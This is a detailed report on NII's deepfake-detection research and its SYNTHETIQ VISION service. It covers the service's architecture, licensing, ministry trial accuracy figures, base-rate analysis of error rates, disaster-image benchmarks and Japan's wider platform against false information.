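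To check a disputed image q, the service estimates the original upload as s = D(q). It then runs its own process again to get r = G(E(s)) and calculates the average pixel difference between r and q. If the service made q, r and q should nearly match. An investigator can inspect the recovered upload and the regenerated image, which are better evidence than a score alone.

The main test used Pix2Pix, a GAN that translates one kind of image into another, on pictures of building façades. The difference ranged from 2.65 to 13.28 for images from the treated process, but was at least 33.00 for real images and at least 35.13 for images from another generator. With a threshold of 20, the method classified every image correctly. Lin and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing these ranges, but any value between about 14 and 32 would have given the same result.

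The method changes the input rather than the finished picture, but this still changes the output, so their claim that the output is unmodified needs some qualification. The PSNR between pictures made with and without the encoder averaged 29.13 decibels, close to the 29.28 for StegaStamp, a conventional watermark in their comparison. The other two watermarks disturbed the picture less. The altered output may well be just as good, since a standard measure of image quality barely changed.

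It is also unclear how the method would perform outside the laboratory. Lin and colleagues point out that provenance labels stored alongside an image can disappear when people repost it, but they report no tests on compressed, cropped or resized copies. Both generators in the study, Pix2Pix and CycleGAN, date from 2017, and neither is a diffusion model. The method also requires installing an encoder in the generator, which a criminal running a private generator has no reason to do.

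### Bots, political advertisements and fact-checks

Sasahara's group used social media data to study who spreads fakes and why people believe them. In a 2021 paper that Echizen lists among the project's main publications, Wentao Xu and Sasahara studied the roles of bots (accounts run by software) on Twitter during the COVID-19 infodemic. A later paper compared how people engaged with bots in English, Japanese and German during the Russo-Ukrainian war.

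In his report for fiscal 2024, Echizen summarises findings that bots help spread disinformation and that YouTube has become a main battleground for it. Bots can spread genuine photographs or text as easily as deepfakes, so detecting fake faces addresses only part of this activity.

To study persuasion directly, the project's researchers also assembled a dataset of propaganda, identified ten communication techniques in it and proposed a way to detect them. The related paper appears to be *Paladin* (2025), in which H. Liu, Yuta Nakashima and Babaguchi examined the intentions behind political advertisement videos. This approach could help with the telephoto photographs, where someone presents a real scene deceptively. It could also help people produce propaganda, and Echizen reports that the team had begun preliminary work on generating it for research.

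Accurate information may still fail to reach the people who need it. The group analysed social media users who voluntarily check facts, but such users may be unusual. JST's review describes online experiments by a different CREST team, led by Kentaro Inui, in which more people than expected avoided fact-checks of false claims they believed. People might avoid deepfake warnings in the same way. In fiscal 2024 Echizen's project ran a pilot for XFinch, an experiment meant to test how effective deepfake detection is.

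### What SYNTHETIQ X takes over

SYNTHETIQ X continues the technical side of this work and extends it to several media at once. This matters because a face detector would not flag, for example, a video that combines genuine pictures with a cloned voice.

The project's annual report for fiscal 2024 lists four aims, which concern attack, defence, prevention and a shared research platform. In the first year, the work on attacks included 3D deepfakes and plans for a large dataset. None of the four aims is specifically about how people respond to fakes, the subject of Sasahara's part of CREST FakeMedia.

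FashionAdv, a method from 2021, is a precedent for the work on prevention, and Echizen presents it alongside the cyber vaccine. It blends specially designed textures into a person's clothes in a photograph so that automatic systems fail to detect the person. Like the vaccine, it protects only pictures that someone treats before sharing.

The platform will hold generators and examples of their output, according to NII. This would allow a stricter test than most of those described so far. Researchers could leave several generators out of a detector's training, produce new fakes with them, and measure how many the detector catches.

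## SYNTHETIQ VISION: the system, its test results and its users

SYNTHETIQ VISION lets companies use the laboratory's face detectors without employing deep-learning specialists. It is a server program with a web API, through which other software sends requests and receives results. For example, a bank's app for opening accounts could call it in the background.

### One file through the system

The client's software uploads a picture or video with an access token that identifies the account. An API server puts the request in a queue, and a second program takes it from the queue and runs the detector, according to a poster by Yasuda, Echizen and colleagues for NII's 2025 open house. The client can do other work in the meantime, which helps with video because a one-minute clip at 30 frames per second contains 1,800 frames.

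The second program finds and scores the faces in each frame. According to DataGrid, it then determines which faces are synthetic and when they appear. If a forger has replaced one of three people in an interview, the result can show which one. The detector looks for traces of synthesis, so it doesn't need earlier pictures of the people. Finally, the server marks the result on a copy of the video, which the client downloads. Companies can also install the program on their own servers.

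NII announced the first version, called SYNTHETIQ, in September 2021. NII's *AIにより生成されたフェイク顔映像を自動判定するプログラム SYNTHETIQ* (2021) describes a service that returned a marked video. By January 2023 the program had its present name and also returned the scores, according to NII's *AIが生成したフェイク顔映像を自動判定するプログラム「SYNTHETIQ VISION」をタレントの Deepfake映像検知に採用* (2023). Scores are more useful to other software because each client can set its own threshold.

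Both announcements cite MesoNet, Capsule-Forensics and the multi-task network as the research behind the program, but the most recent face results come from a detector built on DINOv2. SYNTHETIQ VISION is therefore the name of a series of detectors, and an accuracy figure for one version may not apply to another.

### The 2026 update and the licence

The JStories news report *As deepfake scams spread, a Japanese institute builds detectors to catch them* (July 2026) describes a major update in June. The system could now detect fake images of floods, fires and collapsed buildings, and it ran in the cloud to check large numbers of images quickly. According to the 2025 poster, the system had handled only faces but might support natural scenes in future. The details of the update come from a journalist rather than from NII, and the report gives neither an accuracy figure for disaster images nor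 the name of the model.

JStories also calls the system open source and free to use, which is probably a mistake, because the same article says that NII has licensed the detector since 2023, and NII's own documents describe paid licences. NII's *国立情報学研究所によるフェイク顔映像の真贋自動判定プログラム「SYNTHETIQ VISION」のライセンス事業者を募集* (2023) invited companies to apply for a non-exclusive paid licence, with the right to sublicense where necessary. Licensees would adapt the program for commercial use, supply it to other firms, provide support and marketing, and tell NII what needed improving.

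In November 2024, Echizen described the existing licences as paid, as does the Japanese text of the Personalia project's *About the project*. His group publishes other programs and datasets from its research, which may explain the confusion. NII could have changed the terms in June 2026, but JStories doesn't mention a change or name an open-source licence.

### The communications ministry's trial

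The fullest test results come from a trial that DataGrid ran for Japan's communications ministry between July 2024 and March 2025. NII and Nagoya University helped develop the technology. The newspaper company Nikkei and two fact-checking bodies, the Safer Internet Association and FactCheck Initiative Japan, tried out the tools. The main target was 90% accuracy on faces, Japanese speech and general images.

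| Material | Result | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, older and newer generation methods | 97% | 100% minus EER |
| Faces, commercial generators | Over 98% | Accuracy |
| Japanese speech | 98–99.8% | 100% minus EER |
| Partly altered disaster images | 90.4% | Accuracy |
| Other general images | 89% | Accuracy |
| Video from Sora, Veo 2 and similar programs | 87% | Accuracy |

The 97% for faces corresponds to an equal error rate (EER) of 3%. The team trained this detector on faces from nine generation methods, including GANs and Stable Diffusion. The team used pictures and videos from six commercial services for the second face test. Accuracy ranged from 97.5% for Adobe Firefly to 99.1% for Midjourney. It was slightly below 98% for three of the six services, so the headline figure appears to be an average.

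These results may not be comparable with those of the laboratory's earlier DINOv2 detector, which had a much higher EER of 27.61% on unfamiliar generators. DataGrid doesn't say which generators in its face tests were absent from the training data, so the 3% EER can't be taken as a measure of generalisation. The developers also built the test sets themselves, and DataGrid gives neither the number of faces nor separate rates for missed fakes and false alarms. DataGrid warned that accuracy had already fallen on some new generators, which suggests that the 3% EER would not last without retraining.

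The speech test was stricter on this point, because the team used different synthesis methods for training and testing. The team also simulated noise, compression and echoes. But the speech detector gave one result for a whole recording, so it could not identify a few cloned words in a genuine speech. DataGrid said the model needed further work before SYNTHETIQ VISION could use it.

DataGrid also compared three unnamed foreign tools on the same kinds of material, but the figures are inconsistent. The table shows that 21% of the items one tool flagged were fake, but that the same tool caught 0% of the fakes. The Japanese and English column headings for these two measures are also swapped. The table therefore gives no basis for saying that the Japanese system is better.

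The fact-checkers in the trial mainly helped shape the design. They discussed how results should appear, and the final interface showed a score from 0 to 100%, a sentence on the likely method of generation and a search for similar images. DataGrid also planned to let users report errors and unfamiliar fakes, which it would add to the training data before retraining. DataGrid doesn't report whether the tool made fact-checking faster or more accurate. The company remained involved in the communications ministry's work and exhibited at its March 2026 event, *令和7年度 インターネット上の偽・誤情報等への対策技術の開発・実証事業 成果発信イベント* (2026).

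### What a 3% error rate means for a user

Suppose the face detector has an EER of 3% on a company's images, and the company uses the threshold at which both error rates are 3%. The company checks 10,000 images, of which 100 are fake. The detector catches 97 of the fakes and wrongly flags 3% of the 9,900 genuine images, or 297. About a quarter of the 394 flagged images are fake.

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of fakes and for a higher error rate.

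| EER | Fakes among 10,000 images | Fakes caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,000 | 970 | 270 | 78% |
| 3% | 100 | 97 | 297 | 25% |
| 3% | 10 | About 10 | About 300 | 3% |
| 27.61% | 100 | 72 | 2,733 | 3% |

With 100 fakes and a 3% EER, the detector is still useful as a filter, since staff can find nearly all the fakes by checking 394 images instead of 10,000. But a bank that automatically rejected every flagged customer would turn away three genuine customers for each impostor. In the last row, which uses the earlier detector's EER on unfamiliar generators, staff would have to check 2,805 images to find 72 fakes.

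A company choosing a threshold needs both error rates at several settings, measured on its own kind of material. A single figure such as 97% doesn't provide those rates.

### Fake disaster images

DataGrid had planned to extend the SYNTHETIQ VISION approach to general images, since it doesn't depend on features specific to faces. But for partly altered disaster images, the trial team used MMFusion, an existing model that both classifies an image and outlines the altered region.

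The test images were 834 genuine photographs from a collection called MEDIC and 834 fakes. The team made the fakes by altering parts of disaster pictures with generative AI so that the damage looked worse. These fakes are hard to detect, presumably because most of each one is a genuine photograph. The released version of MMFusion was 64.4% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. After the team retrained it on the new dataset, its accuracy rose to 90.4%.

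The model also outlined altered regions more accurately. In DataGrid's measurements at a fixed threshold, its F1 score, which combines how much of the altered region the model finds with how much of its outline is correct, rose from 53.2% to 76.8%. DataGrid still considered the model suitable mainly for researchers and AI engineers at that stage. It is unclear whether NII used the model in the June 2026 update.

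The retraining and test images came from the same dataset, so the 90.4% does not show how well the model would work on images edited with other programs. *Forged Calamity* (Phan, Tran and colleagues, 2026), which Echizen co-authored, studies this problem. Its benchmark contains 6,000 genuine images of earthquakes, fires, floods and thunderstorms, and 24,000 images that four diffusion models created entirely from written prompts.

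They trained each detector on 1,500 genuine earthquake images and 1,500 fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then tested it on other disasters and generators. The table shows the percentage of fakes caught by the detector that used DINOv2.

| Disaster | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Stable Diffusion XL | PixArt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Used in training | 97.5% | 88.0% | 89.0% |
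| Flood | 92.0% | 78.6% | 58.7% | 35.6% |
| Thunderstorm | 57.6% | 58.8% | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Fire | 45.4% | 19.9% | 8.8% | 1.5% |

Switching to a new generator had a limited effect on the detector as long as the images still showed earthquakes. When the subject changed to fire, the share of fakes it caught fell to 45.4%, even with the same generator. Changing both often made the detector almost useless. It still recognised at least 93% of genuine images from the other three disasters, so it failed mainly by accepting fakes as real.

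Phan and colleagues put the losses across detectors at up to 50%, which looks mild beside these figures. The difference may come from averaging results on real and fake images. When a test has equal numbers of each, a detector that labels every image genuine is still 50% accurate, so a fall from nearly 100% to 50% can mean that it no longer catches any fakes.

Retraining can also make a detector worse at some tasks. Phan and colleagues tested ADOF, a compact detector that focuses on fine image detail, both as released and after training on the earthquake set. The released version caught 99.2% of the fire images generated by Stable Diffusion XL but wrongly flagged 14.9% of genuine fire photographs. The earthquake-trained version wrongly flagged 2.7% of the genuine photographs but caught 24.8% of the same fakes. Retraining MMFusion could similarly have made it worse at other tasks, which DataGrid's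 test was not designed to check.

The benchmark is deliberately harsh. It tests detectors trained on a single disaster and a single generator, which no sensible operator would do in practice, so the results do not estimate SYNTHETIQ VISION's accuracy. They suggest that its developers need training images from many kinds of disaster, and that a test should include some subjects and some generators that were left out of training.

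### Genuine footage of the wrong event

Some false disaster reports contain no synthetic media. After the earthquake on Japan's Noto peninsula in January 2024, people posted footage of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami as if it showed the new disaster. This footage is genuine, like the telephoto photographs from the pandemic. If a detector correctly classifies it as real, a viewer might take that result as support for the false caption.

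To help check whether footage existed before the event, the trial's tool sends a suspicious picture to Google's image search and lists the matches with their page titles, addresses and dates of last update. A picture that appears on a page from 2011, for example, cannot show an earthquake in 2024. The tool ranks the matches by visual similarity, using one measure that compares the structure of two images directly and another that compares them with a neural network.

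DataGrid judged this tool ready for fact-checkers but gives no success rate. A search can find only pictures that Google has indexed, and the date of a page's last update may be much later than the picture's first publication, so a fact-checker still has to open and read the older page.

The tool can also read C2PA records, signed labels attached to a file that state who created it and when. These could show when a picture was created without a search, but only if someone attached a record and it survived reposting.

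### Companies, the national platform and the advisory board

The best-documented customer is CyberAgent, a Japanese internet company. Since 2021 it has run Digital Twin Label, a service that makes official 3D doubles of celebrities for advertisements and events. CyberAgent adopted SYNTHETIQ VISION to look for deepfakes of people registered with the service. NII announced this in January 2023 as the first use of such a detector in a commercial service in Japan, although Echizen says the licence dates from 2022. Neither NII nor JST reports how many deepfakes CyberAgent has found.

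A second company, which Echizen doesn't name, took a licence in 2022 to detect deepfakes in online identity checks. He mentions several other paying licensees without giving their names or uses. From conversations with customers, he also identified film companies, newsrooms, social media platforms, police and video call providers as potential users.

NII's detectors are also due to become part of a larger national platform. Fujitsu announced in October 2024 that it was leading nine organisations in developing a system to assess false information, with funding from the K Program, which also supports SYNTHETIQ X. According to Electronics Media's *Fujitsu to combat fake news in collaboration with leading Japanese organizations*, NII's task is to detect synthetic images, video and audio, identify how they were made and which areas were altered, and attach a confidence score.

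That score is one of several pieces of evidence. NEC turns the content of images and recordings into text and compares it with the accompanying post. Osaka University collects sensor data, which could help check a claim about conditions in a particular place. Fujitsu and Keio University link all the evidence in a graph, and Fujitsu's software looks for contradictions. Three other universities, including Sasahara's group, estimate how far a false claim might spread and how much harm it could do.

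This design addresses the problem with the Noto footage, because the platform could find a claim false even when the video is genuine. Yamagishi likewise says in Inquirer Technology's *Japan advances technologies to combat disinformation* (2025) that judging information requires many kinds of data as well as deepfake analysis. According to the article, people may also reject a correct deepfake warning when it conflicts with their beliefs. Nagoya Institute of Technology is working on an interface that takes such reactions into account.

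The consortium planned to finish development by the end of March 2026. JStories reports that it had a prototype by mid-2025 and began trials with fact-checkers and government offices, with companies and newsrooms to follow from fiscal 2026. In a June 2026 interview, *Can Disinformation Be Prevented?*, Fujitsu still described its work as a move towards practical use. This suggests that the platform was still in trials rather than in general service.

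NII's international advisory board assessed the laboratory's progress in March 2026. Its five members rated each research centre on a path from building something, through use, to impact (Baldwin, Dengal and colleagues, 2026, *Report of the NII IAB Meeting (2026)*). They define use as a significant user base and impact as substantial improvement in social or economic indicators. They rated Echizen's centre "[Build → Use] → Impact". Their comments on other centres suggest that the brackets mark what a centre has already achieved. If so, the board thinks Echizen's centre has users but has not yet had wider impact. The board gives no user numbers for SYNTHETIQ VISION, but it estimates that 3 million people use NII's academic network, which it credits with clear impact.
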